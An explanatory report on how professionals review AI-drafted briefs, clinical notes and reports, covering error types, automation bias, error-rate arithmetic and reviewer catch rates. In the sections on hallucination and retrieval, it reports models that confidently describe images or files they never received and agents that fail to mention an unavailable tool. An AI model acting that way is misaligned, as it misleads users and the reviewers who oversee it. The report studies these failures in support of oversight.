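# Human review of AI output for factual errors and norm violations in professional work

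## What reviewing AI output involves and how its success is measured

In human-in-the-loop review, a person examines the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and can correct or reject it before anyone uses it. In professional work the output is usually a text, such as a court brief, a discharge summary or a consultant's report. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes the draft. A lawyer, doctor or analyst reads it, corrects any problems and signs it, and is then responsible for it much as if no AI had been involved.

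Professionals need to review AI drafts because the drafts contain errors that the style does not reveal. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on who is responsible for the mistakes of AI systems, notes that a database with no matching record returns nothing, while a language model returns an answer whether or not it has the knowledge to give one. Supported sentences and invented ones, commonly called "hallucinations", have the same fluent tone, so a reviewer has to compare the draft with something outside it.

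### From prompt to signature

Suppose a hospital doctor is sending a patient home after a week on the ward. (The patient and the mistakes that follow are invented.) The doctor asks a drafting tool for a discharge summary, the letter that tells the patient's family doctor what happened and what to do next. The tool pulls the admission notes, drug chart and test results from the record and passes them to a language model, along with instructions that the hospital's IT staff wrote months earlier. The model writes a two-page draft. Some tools then automatically flag passages that they cannot match to a source. The draft appears on the doctor's screen above a button marked "approve".

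The reviewer checks the AI's output before it takes effect. Once a doctor sends an AI-drafted letter, for example, somebody prescribes from it. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, treats this review as the stage where oversight can matter most, because a person can still step in.

### What the reviewer is looking for

A factual error is a statement that is false or that its cited source does not support. For example, the draft letter might give the dose of a blood pressure drug as 50 mg when the drug chart has 25 mg. An omission that makes the work misleading is also a factual error. If the letter lists the current drugs correctly but omits that the ward stopped another drug because it was damaging the patient's kidneys, the family doctor may well restart it.

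A norm violation is a breach of a law, a professional duty, a house rule or a standard of good practice, and a draft can contain one even if every sentence is true. For example, the summary may correctly record the patient's depression, but if the system addresses a copy to the patient's employer without consent, sending it would breach the patient's confidentiality.

Factual errors and norm violations overlap more in law. The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, as reported in LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), requires lawyers to correct misstatements of law and fact before they file anything, and also "a failure to include controlling legal authority", meaning a decision that binds the court. A brief that credits a court with a ruling it never made contains a factual error. A brief that describes six real cases accurately but omits the binding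 one that went the other way contains both a factual error and a norm violation, because the omission misleads the judge and breaches the lawyer's duty of candor. An accurate letter to the opposing side that repeats what the client said in confidence violates a norm but contains no factual error.

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a 237-page review of its welfare compliance system that it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte $290,000 to write. The review cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problem because the review credited a constitutional law professor there with a book that he had never heard of and that was far outside her field. Deloitte corrected the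 references and agreed to refund its last instalment, but maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood.

The corrected version also disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to BusinessNow's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government*, the original did not mention this. Where a contract or house rule requires such disclosure, omitting it is a norm violation even if every footnote is accurate.

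Similar stories have followed. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that attached real researchers' names to fake studies. *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations* (Moon, 2026) covers a paper by KPMG, and TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* covers several by PwC. These are press accounts of documents that somebody happened to check after publication. They establish that bad references get past large firms with plenty of staff, but they don't show how often.

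Some writers use one word for both factual errors and norm violations. Chaturvedi and colleagues, for instance, count the breach of a stated norm as one of five types of hallucination. Separating the two is more practical for a reviewer, because checking the cited source will expose a false statement but won't show whether the client agreed to publication.

Errors of commission and errors of omission also have to be looked for differently. The wrong dose is an error of commission. It appears in the letter, so the doctor can check it against the chart. The missing kidney warning is an error of omission, and the doctor could check every line of the letter without noticing it. To find it, the doctor has to start from the record and decide what the letter should contain before looking at the draft.

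### Where the person stands

A doctor who reads every summary before it goes out is in the loop, but a person can also oversee an AI system less directly. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* distinguish human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) use "over the loop" for an arrangement close to human-in-command, and describe how each arrangement tends to fail.

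Someone on the loop monitors a stream of outputs and steps in when something looks wrong. In the hospital, this might be a ward manager who watches complaints and flagged letters but does not read the rest. The usual failure is fading attention, which too many alerts make worse. Someone over the loop sets policy. In the hospital, the medical director decides which letters the tool may draft at all and reviews the totals every quarter. This scales well, but harm to a particular patient is discovered late. Approving each output gives the tightest control but is the slowest method, and when volume is high, reviewers start approving outputs without properly checking them.

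Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining the positions according to the stakes. One way is selective review, in which a person reviews only some outputs, chosen by the system's confidence, the stakes, or both. Selection by confidence depends on that confidence being calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements to which the system assigns a 90% probability are right.

### Substantive review and formal sign-off

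Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial review. A doctor who compares a letter with the patient's chart before signing it has done the first kind, while one who signs after glancing at the first paragraph and finding that it reads well has done the second. The signature looks the same either way, so a signed document is weak evidence that anyone checked it.

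The EDPS considers oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions rather than being a procedural formality. If a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person is formally responsible for the final decision.

Workload alone can turn one kind of reviewer into the other. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine an AI agent at a lender that proposes reminders, restructured loans and account freezes, with a human reviewing about 300 proposals a day. Over an eight-hour day with no breaks, the reviewer has 96 seconds for each proposal, including the account freezes. They borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a reviewer in this position, who takes the blame for the system's failures without the authority or information to prevent them.

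Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that substantive review requires evidence, citations, information about uncertainty and clear criteria. That seems right as a minimum. But they note that most independent evaluations of human oversight were done under simulated conditions, so their list is supported more by argument than by measurement in real offices.

### Automation bias

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss errors through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. The idea comes from aviation research. As airlines handed more flight tasks to computers to reduce pilot error, the psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center studied whether the computers were creating new errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates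 used a simplified flight simulator, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were always accurate.

The aid gave no alert on six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students working without it. On six other events the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the bad advice an average of 3.92 times. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. The group with the aid handled more of the 100 events correctly overall (88.67 against 83.68), but the aid made performance worse in the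 cases where it was wrong, which are the cases organisations add human reviewers to catch.

Skitka calls these two failures omission and commission errors. In that study, the terms describe what the person did (missing an event or obeying a wrong instruction), not what a draft lacks or contains. The participants were also undergraduates watching gauges, which differs from professionals reading a legal brief. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experimental literature and found the bias in experts as well as novices, and found that training did not reliably correct it.

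### Counting errors before and after review

The success of a review depends on how many errors there are before and after it. The error rate, p, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer finds and corrects. Reviewers also sometimes introduce errors, as when a doctor mistakes an unusual but correct dose for a slip and changes it to the usual one. The false correction rate, s, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong.

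Suppose the hospital's tool drafts 100 summaries, of which 20 are wrong, so p = 0.2. The reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones (d = 0.6) and spoils 1% of the correct ones (s = 0.01).

| | Before review | Correct after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Correct drafts | 80 | 79.2 | 0.8 |
| All drafts | 100 | 91.2 | 8.8 |

(Four-fifths of a draft is an average over many batches.) The last column holds everything that is wrong once the reviewer has finished. Its first entry is the wrong drafts multiplied by the share missed, 20 × 0.4. Its second is the correct drafts multiplied by the share spoiled, 80 × 0.01. Written for any batch, as a share of the whole, this becomes

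residual error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)s

which here is 0.08 + 0.008, or 8.8%. The reviewer has cut the error rate by more than half, and about one letter in eleven still goes out wrong. A manager might reasonably conclude that the tool needs fixing more than the reviewer does. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) takes that line, holding that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be in production.

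One way people misapply the formula is by confusing rates per claim with rates per document. If 2% of individual claims are wrong and errors fall independently, a draft of ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a draft of fifty claims has a 64% chance. The same set of fifty-claim drafts could therefore be described as 2% wrong or 64% wrong. Catch rates also depend on the unit. A reviewer who catches each false claim with probability 0.6 will catch all the false claims in a draft with three of them only about 22% of the time.

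The formula also assumes that the reviewer repairs each error found, so rejecting output changes the result. If the doctor threw out the 12 bad letters instead, 88 would go out with 8.8 of them wrong, which is 10%. The residual error rate also treats all errors equally, so a misspelled street name counts as much as a doubled dose unless the organisation tallies serious errors separately.

The catch rate is the hardest number to obtain, because the errors a reviewer missed don't appear in the reviewer's own records. EDPS's checklist suggests tracking both the error detection rate and how often people override the system. Override frequency is easy to log but ambiguous. A reviewer who overrides two drafts in a hundred may have caught every error, if only two drafts were wrong, or one error in ten, if twenty were. Telling these cases apart requires knowing where the errors are. The checklist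 offers two methods: auditing a fixed sample of past decisions, such as 10%, and regularly injecting anomalies to see whether operators respond. Such an anomaly is a seeded error, a known mistake planted in the review queue to measure the catch rate.

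## Estimating how often the AI gets facts wrong

The number of errors a reviewer has to find depends on p, the error rate before review. Published tests give a rough idea of p, but they measure such different things that it is easy to use the wrong figure. An organisation that wants to know the rate in its own drafts has to measure it. This section starts with why errors occur, because the causes also help predict where in a draft they will appear.

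### Why language models state falsehoods

In pretraining, developers fit a language model to a huge body of text so that it assigns a probability to any given passage. In post-training, they turn it into a useful assistant, largely by rewarding the answers they prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces false statements even if the training text contains none, and that post-training then rewards the model for guessing.

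Their argument about pretraining compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If it gives a statement a probability above a certain cut-off, count that as "valid", and otherwise as "error". (The cut-off is one divided by the number of possible false statements.) The share of items it gets wrong is its misclassification rate, and Kalai and colleagues prove that

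share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The proof covers two ways a model can fail the test. It can accept false statements, which means it gives them a fairly high probability and so will also write them fairly often. It can also reject true statements, because it gives each of them a very low probability. If the model is calibrated at the cut-off, low-probability statements make up the same share of its output as of the training text. Those statements are all true in the training text but nearly all false in the output, because there are so many more false statements to choose from. Both kinds of failure therefore produce false text. The factor of 2 arises because each kind can occur in only one half of the test.

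The two terms subtracted at the end are usually small. The first is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which for a person's birthday is 1 to 364. The second, δ, measures how miscalibrated the model is at the cut-off, and the standard training objective pushes it towards zero. Without these two terms, a model that would misclassify 10% of statements on some subject will write false ones at least 20% of the time.

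The bound is therefore higher on subjects where true and false statements are hard to tell apart. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has not seen a particular date often enough has no other way to work it out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already analyzed a version of this case, showing that the rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the number of things that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

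In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave the wrong title and year. They would have had no trouble with Einstein's dissertation, which is far better known. A lawyer can likewise expect more errors about minor judgments than about landmark ones, and an analyst can expect more about little-cited papers than about well-known ones. The invented book that Deloitte's Australian report credited to a real law professor fits this pattern.

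Models also make errors for reasons other than rare facts. Some are bad at a task. DeepSeek-V3, for example, repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the same company's R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and found one. Questions unlike anything in the training text also cause errors, as do falsehoods in that text.

Even so, a finished product doesn't have to make false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could look up a fixed list of questions in a database and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never be wrong, but it would no longer be calibrated in the sense the proof requires. Post-training could move models in that direction, yet they still guess.

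Kalai and colleagues answer that developers tune models to do well on tests, and that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They looked at ten widely used benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

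In *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, Hetzscholdt (2026) quotes a comparison of two OpenAI models that shows the effect clearly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by the first column puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it produces nearly three times as many falsehoods. (Hetzscholdt credits the essay to Claude, an AI model, so anyone who relies on its figures should check them against OpenAI's originals.)

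Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers. With a threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and a model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and the same model should answer. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Their argument about post-training is based on the arithmetic of scoring and a survey of tests, not on an experiment that trained models under both schemes. The argument is plausible, and the comparison above at least shows that a model can abstain far more while losing very little accuracy.

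### Errors that remain when the source is available

Most professional tools search a database or the user's files and pass the relevant text to the model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. It should help most with rare facts, since the model no longer has to have memorised them, but it can still go wrong in at least three ways.

The model can misread its input. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that courts now recognise fake quotations from real cases and misstatements of what real cases decided, as well as cases that don't exist. Looking up the case name catches only the nonexistent cases. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, reports that one speech recognition system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for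 at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

When context is missing, the model may also fill the gap with whatever such documents usually contain. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, interviewed eight psychiatrists who had tried a note-drafting tool on actors playing patients. One psychiatrist had asked "could you hear any voices", and the note recorded that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist was pleased with the translation, but Bokhari and colleagues were more wary because such wording can imply that the clinician assessed a symptom in a way they had not. Another note described a patient's mood as euphoric when it was not.

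The third possibility is that the model doesn't receive the file's full text. An upload fails, a scanned PDF contains no readable text, a link leads to a login page, or a long document gets cut off partway. The model may then use the file name and the request to write a typical summary of that kind of document. Hetzscholdt quotes tests in which OpenAI removed images from the prompt. The 2025 model o3 still confidently answered questions about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

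Newer models are better at this, though the published comparisons are mostly relative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's safety tests of the model. In one test, the model gets a task that needs web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran this test without the standard instructions that its products add to discourage such behaviour.

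AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, can have the right information and still not use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The typical error occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. The systems were older, an AI model annotated the runs, and a sample of failures cannot give an error rate. But the findings suggest that somebody reviewing an agent's report should check the early steps as well as the conclusion.

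### What tests of current models show

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, contains difficult factual questions about law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% of the questions wrong and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%.

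Those 12 wrong answers per 100 questions are 12% of all questions, about 13% of the questions the model answered, and about 57% of the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis calls the last figure the hallucination rate. It is a useful measure of how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one, but anyone who mistook it for p would conclude that more than half of every draft was false.

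Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has a rate of 8%, just behind the Gemini 4 models. It presumably achieves this by declining most of the questions, so its drafts would contain few false statements but also little information.

Models have improved a lot over the past year. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. The benchmark has since dropped its easiest questions, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 67 understates the improvement. But a newer model does not always make fewer errors. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory, and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones.

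*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. The questions were grouped into families of four near-identical ones, and when a model had to get every question in a family right four times, the same five averaged 85.8%. Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, which matters for anyone whose drafts rely on charts or scanned forms. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so models should do better on ordinary easy questions.

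Selection has an even stronger effect in OpenAI's main factuality test for GPT-6 Astra, which uses ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in everyday use. The results are therefore good evidence about which model to buy, but they don't help in estimating p.

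Test settings also matter. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement of Astra includes a disclaimer saying the model's scores are the highest it achieved at any effort level, while a workplace tool may well run at a lower one. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

The reported error rate for one model can change from one publication to the next. In a 2025 chart based on real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses had at least one major error. According to Aigazine, a later OpenAI system card gave 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses for a model of the same name. The rate for claims fell by about three quarters, while the rate for responses rose by about half. Different prompts, graders or model versions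 could each explain these changes, which a reader who saw only one of the four figures would miss.

### Legal research, news and clinical notes

Tests on a profession's own tasks should be more useful than general ones, but they tend to lag behind the models. In law, people still quote a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues that asked general chatbots about federal court cases. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), the rate of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Tools built for legal research did better because they retrieve real documents. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found rates of 17% to 33%. Both results describe models several generations old, so neither should be used in a 2027 budget.

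Newer legal tests cover whole pieces of work. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, with 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria and check it against the task's source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit, which is close to how a supervising partner would judge it. However, a failed task may be incomplete rather than false, so the score is only a lower limit on the share of work that is factually sound, and it can't be compared directly with the earlier range of 17% to 33%.

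Court records show that false citations still reach judges, including in filings by prominent firms as late as April 2026. A database kept by the scholar Damien Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases by the start of June 2026, about 60% of them involving people without a lawyer. This count cannot be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many other filings used AI, either without errors or with errors that nobody noticed.

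There is less evidence on error rates for news. AA-Omniscience has no news category, and a test of recall would be a poor guide anyway, because journalists mostly write about events that happen after a model's training ends. For these events, accuracy depends on whether the tool retrieves the right reports and represents them fairly. A newsroom would do best to start with a sample of its own AI output.

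The most informative figures are for clinical notes, because researchers have compared AI drafts with transcripts sentence by sentence. O'Kane and colleagues reviewed 57 studies published up to the end of 2025 and report that 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content, while 3.45% of transcript sentences had content missing from the note. Of the inventions, 44% could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. This means about 0.65% of note sentences contained a serious invention and about 0.58% of transcript sentences had a serious omission. Because a transcript is usually much longer than the note, a typical consultation probably produces more serious omissions than serious inventions.

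Much of this evidence comes from simulations and single sites, and O'Kane and colleagues have low confidence in it. The products also differ a great deal. When several drafted notes of the same consultation, only 35.8% of statements were consistent between them. A hospital therefore can't assume that one product's published error rate applies to another.

Notes written by clinicians also contain errors. In a direct comparison, the AI tools omitted less than clinicians did but invented more. An organisation deciding whether to adopt a tool also needs to know the error rate of its current documents, and it can use the same method to measure both.

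### Choosing the unit

The hospital in the earlier example wants to know p for its discharge summaries. It first has to decide whether to count claims, which shows where the tool goes wrong, or whole summaries, which shows how many patients the errors affect. Each claim should be small enough to be either right or wrong. "Started ramipril 2.5 mg daily on 3 March for high blood pressure" contains five claims, because the drug, dose, frequency, date or reason could each be false.

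Suppose each letter makes 40 claims and each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that one claim is right is 0.99, so if errors are independent the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or 0.669. About 33% of the letters contain at least one error. In general, for n claims,

share of documents with an error = 1 − (1 − claim error rate)ⁿ

| Claim error rate | 10 claims | 40 claims | 100 claims |
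|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

A hospital that wants no more than 5% of its 40-claim letters to contain an error needs a claim error rate of about 0.13%.

Real errors are not independent. If the tool fails to load the drug chart, every dose in that letter may be wrong, while other letters have no errors. With 1% of claims wrong, 100 letters contain 40 errors. If these errors come in clumps of four, they affect only 10 letters, compared with 33 if they were independent. The results from Kelly and colleagues show this kind of clumping. If failures were independent, a model that gets 97% of single attempts right would get all 16 attempts at a family of questions right only 61% of the time, but the best five models averaged 85.8%. The formula is therefore best used as a warning about long documents, and the hospital has to count the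 letters that contain errors to find their true share.

Omissions need a separate count because a missing fact is not among the claims in the letter. The natural measure is the share of required items that the letters left out.

### Drawing the sample and making the answer key

The hospital should randomly sample real drafts, saved before anyone edits them. Letters that drew complaints will overstate the error rate, for the same reason that OpenAI's flagged conversations do, and letters that a doctor has already corrected will understate it. The drafts should come from the model version and settings that staff use, and the hospital should sample again after the supplier changes the model.

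An average error rate can hide a group for whom the tool works badly. O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognition makes more errors with non-native English speakers, and more with Black patients than with white ones. If the drafts start from recorded speech, it makes sense to check a fixed number of drafts from each group, and to calculate the overall rate by weighting each group's error rate by its share of all drafts.

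The hospital then needs an answer key that lists what each letter should have contained. A clinician should write it from the patient's record before seeing the draft, as when looking for omissions. Ideally, two people write the key independently and a third settles their disagreements, at least for part of the sample.

Answer keys contain more mistakes than one might expect. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions to be simple and kept 251 question families in which at least three out of four people had solved the original question. An audit then removed 115 of them (46%) for ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers, grading problems, or variants that changed the task. Clinical records are messier than these questions, so when a draft and the key disagree, someone should check the record before counting an error.

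Using a second AI model as the grader saves time, but its grades need checking. Kelly and colleagues had one model grade the answers and another re-examine those marked wrong, and the re-examination flagged only 3% of these as possibly right. That audit did not cover answers marked right, so it could not reveal errors that the grader had missed. Missed errors are more worrying for an organisation estimating p, because they make the tool look safer than it is. A person should re-grade a small random sample of the passes as well as the failures.

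### Putting an interval around the result

Suppose the hospital checks 100 letters and finds six with a factual error. Its best estimate of the error rate is 6%, but another 100 letters might easily have contained three or ten with errors. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample, here about 3% to 12%. (This uses Wilson's method, which is reliable when errors are rare and is available in most statistics software.) Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many letters. If 24 letters out of 400 had errors, the estimate would still be 6%, but the interval would narrow to between 4% and 9%.

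It is easy to read too much into a sample with no errors. If the true error rate were 3%, each letter would have a 97% chance of being clean, and 100 letters would all be clean with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. That is unlikely, but not unlikely enough to rule out a rate just below 3%. The usual shortcut for the 95% upper confidence limit is to divide three by the sample size, which gives 3% for 100 letters. A hospital that sends 1,000 letters a month could find no errors in a sample of 100 and still be sending out nearly 30 wrong letters a month. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 letters without an error.

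*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted hallucinations in models' answers about stroke care. OpenAI's o3 had nine in October 2025, while by June 2026 Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and several others had none. The improvement is real, but a model with no observed errors may still have a true error rate above zero, and how far above depends on how many answers were checked. If a model made no errors in 50 answers, its true rate could still be nearly 6%.

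Counting claims instead of letters makes the sample look bigger than it is. If the hospital checks 25 letters with 40 claims each, it has 1,000 claims, but claims in the same letter tend to be right or wrong together. The standard correction divides the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of claims per letter and r is the correlation between claims in the same letter. Even with a weak correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, so the 1,000 claims carry about as much information as 340 independent ones. For the same amount of checking, the hospital would learn more by checking ten randomly chosen claims in each of 100 letters, which lowers the divisor to 1.45 and raises the effective sample to about 690.

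## Estimating how many errors reviewers will catch

In published experiments, the catch rate, d, ranges from about 20% to over 90%. Professionals who read through a fluent draft and approve it tend to catch between a third and a half of the errors, while people who compare a text with its source word by word catch far more. An organisation that knows its AI's error rate therefore also has to work out which of these situations applies to its reviewers.

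### Doctors approving drafted text

Some clinics use a language model to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and a doctor edits and sends each reply. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each doctor worked through 18 messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's summary of the experiment, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, so d was about 0.33. Only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed in a survey that the drafts were trustworthy.

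Many of the doctors who missed an error had edited the draft. According to epocrates, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, well below the share they missed. So in roughly three reviews out of ten, a doctor changed something else and left the error in. A clinic that counted every edited draft as checked would overestimate its catch rate.

Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts give only 80 chances to catch an error. If these chances were independent, the 95% interval for d would run from about 24% to 45%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the result depends heavily on which four errors the researchers chose.

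Review looks much more effective in other evidence. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) studied 217 notes that doctors at two US health organisations dictated in 2016 and speech recognition software transcribed. Human review reduced the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could plausibly affect the patient's care, from 63.6% to 7.8%. Each note was reviewed twice, first by a professional transcriptionist and then by the doctor who had dictated it. O'Kane and colleagues report these figures in a 2026 discussion of AI note-taking tools, but the software in the study did not use generative AI.

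| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors | Errors removed at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's transcript | 63.6% | 468 | |
| After the transcriptionist's edits | 14.7% | 41 | 91% |
| After the doctor's review and signature | 7.8% | 21 | 49% |

(The last column follows from the error counts, and is net of any new errors that the reviewer introduced.)

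The transcriptionists removed most of the errors. The signing doctors, whose position is closest to that of someone approving an AI draft, removed 20 of the 41 errors that reached them, or 49%, a rough figure given the small number of errors. Having dictated the notes themselves gave the doctors an advantage, but the errors that got past a transcriptionist were probably harder than average to spot. Even so, the doctors' 49% is much closer to the one third in Biro's experiment than the overall fall from 63.6% to 7.8% suggests.

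### Having something to check against

Transcriptionists edit text for a living, usually while listening to the recording, so they can check each word against it. Many of the software's errors were also obvious nonsense, such as "initiated on layman will try therapy" for "initiated on lamotrigine therapy" (lamotrigine is an epilepsy drug). A language model's errors are rarely that obvious, so an equally careful editor would probably catch fewer than 91% of the errors in an AI draft.

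Even a dedicated search against a reliable source misses some errors. Zhou and colleagues had two annotators check a subset of the notes only for errors. Each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, although most of the errors that only one of them found were minor.

Reviewers often have no recording or other exact source to check the output against, so they must think of a check that would expose the error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits the program itself. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning an error that the built-in tests did not detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

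In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked how far participants got towards such a check.

| Step reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
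|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.)

Almost all participants checked something, but they most often missed the defect because their checks were generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent whether its own code was correct. In five attempts, the participant saw evidence of the defect on the screen but did not recognise what it meant. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Similarly, a doctor who rereads a discharge letter to see whether it makes sense can miss a wrong dose, because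 the letter still makes sense with the error in it.

Ease of checking may also explain why AI helps doctors so much in some kinds of screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence, including a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and had 44% less reading to do. In a colonoscopy trial, an AI that pointed out possible growths during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. In both cases the AI marks a place on an image that the doctor can then look at. When the AI instead writes out a diagnosis, checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently.

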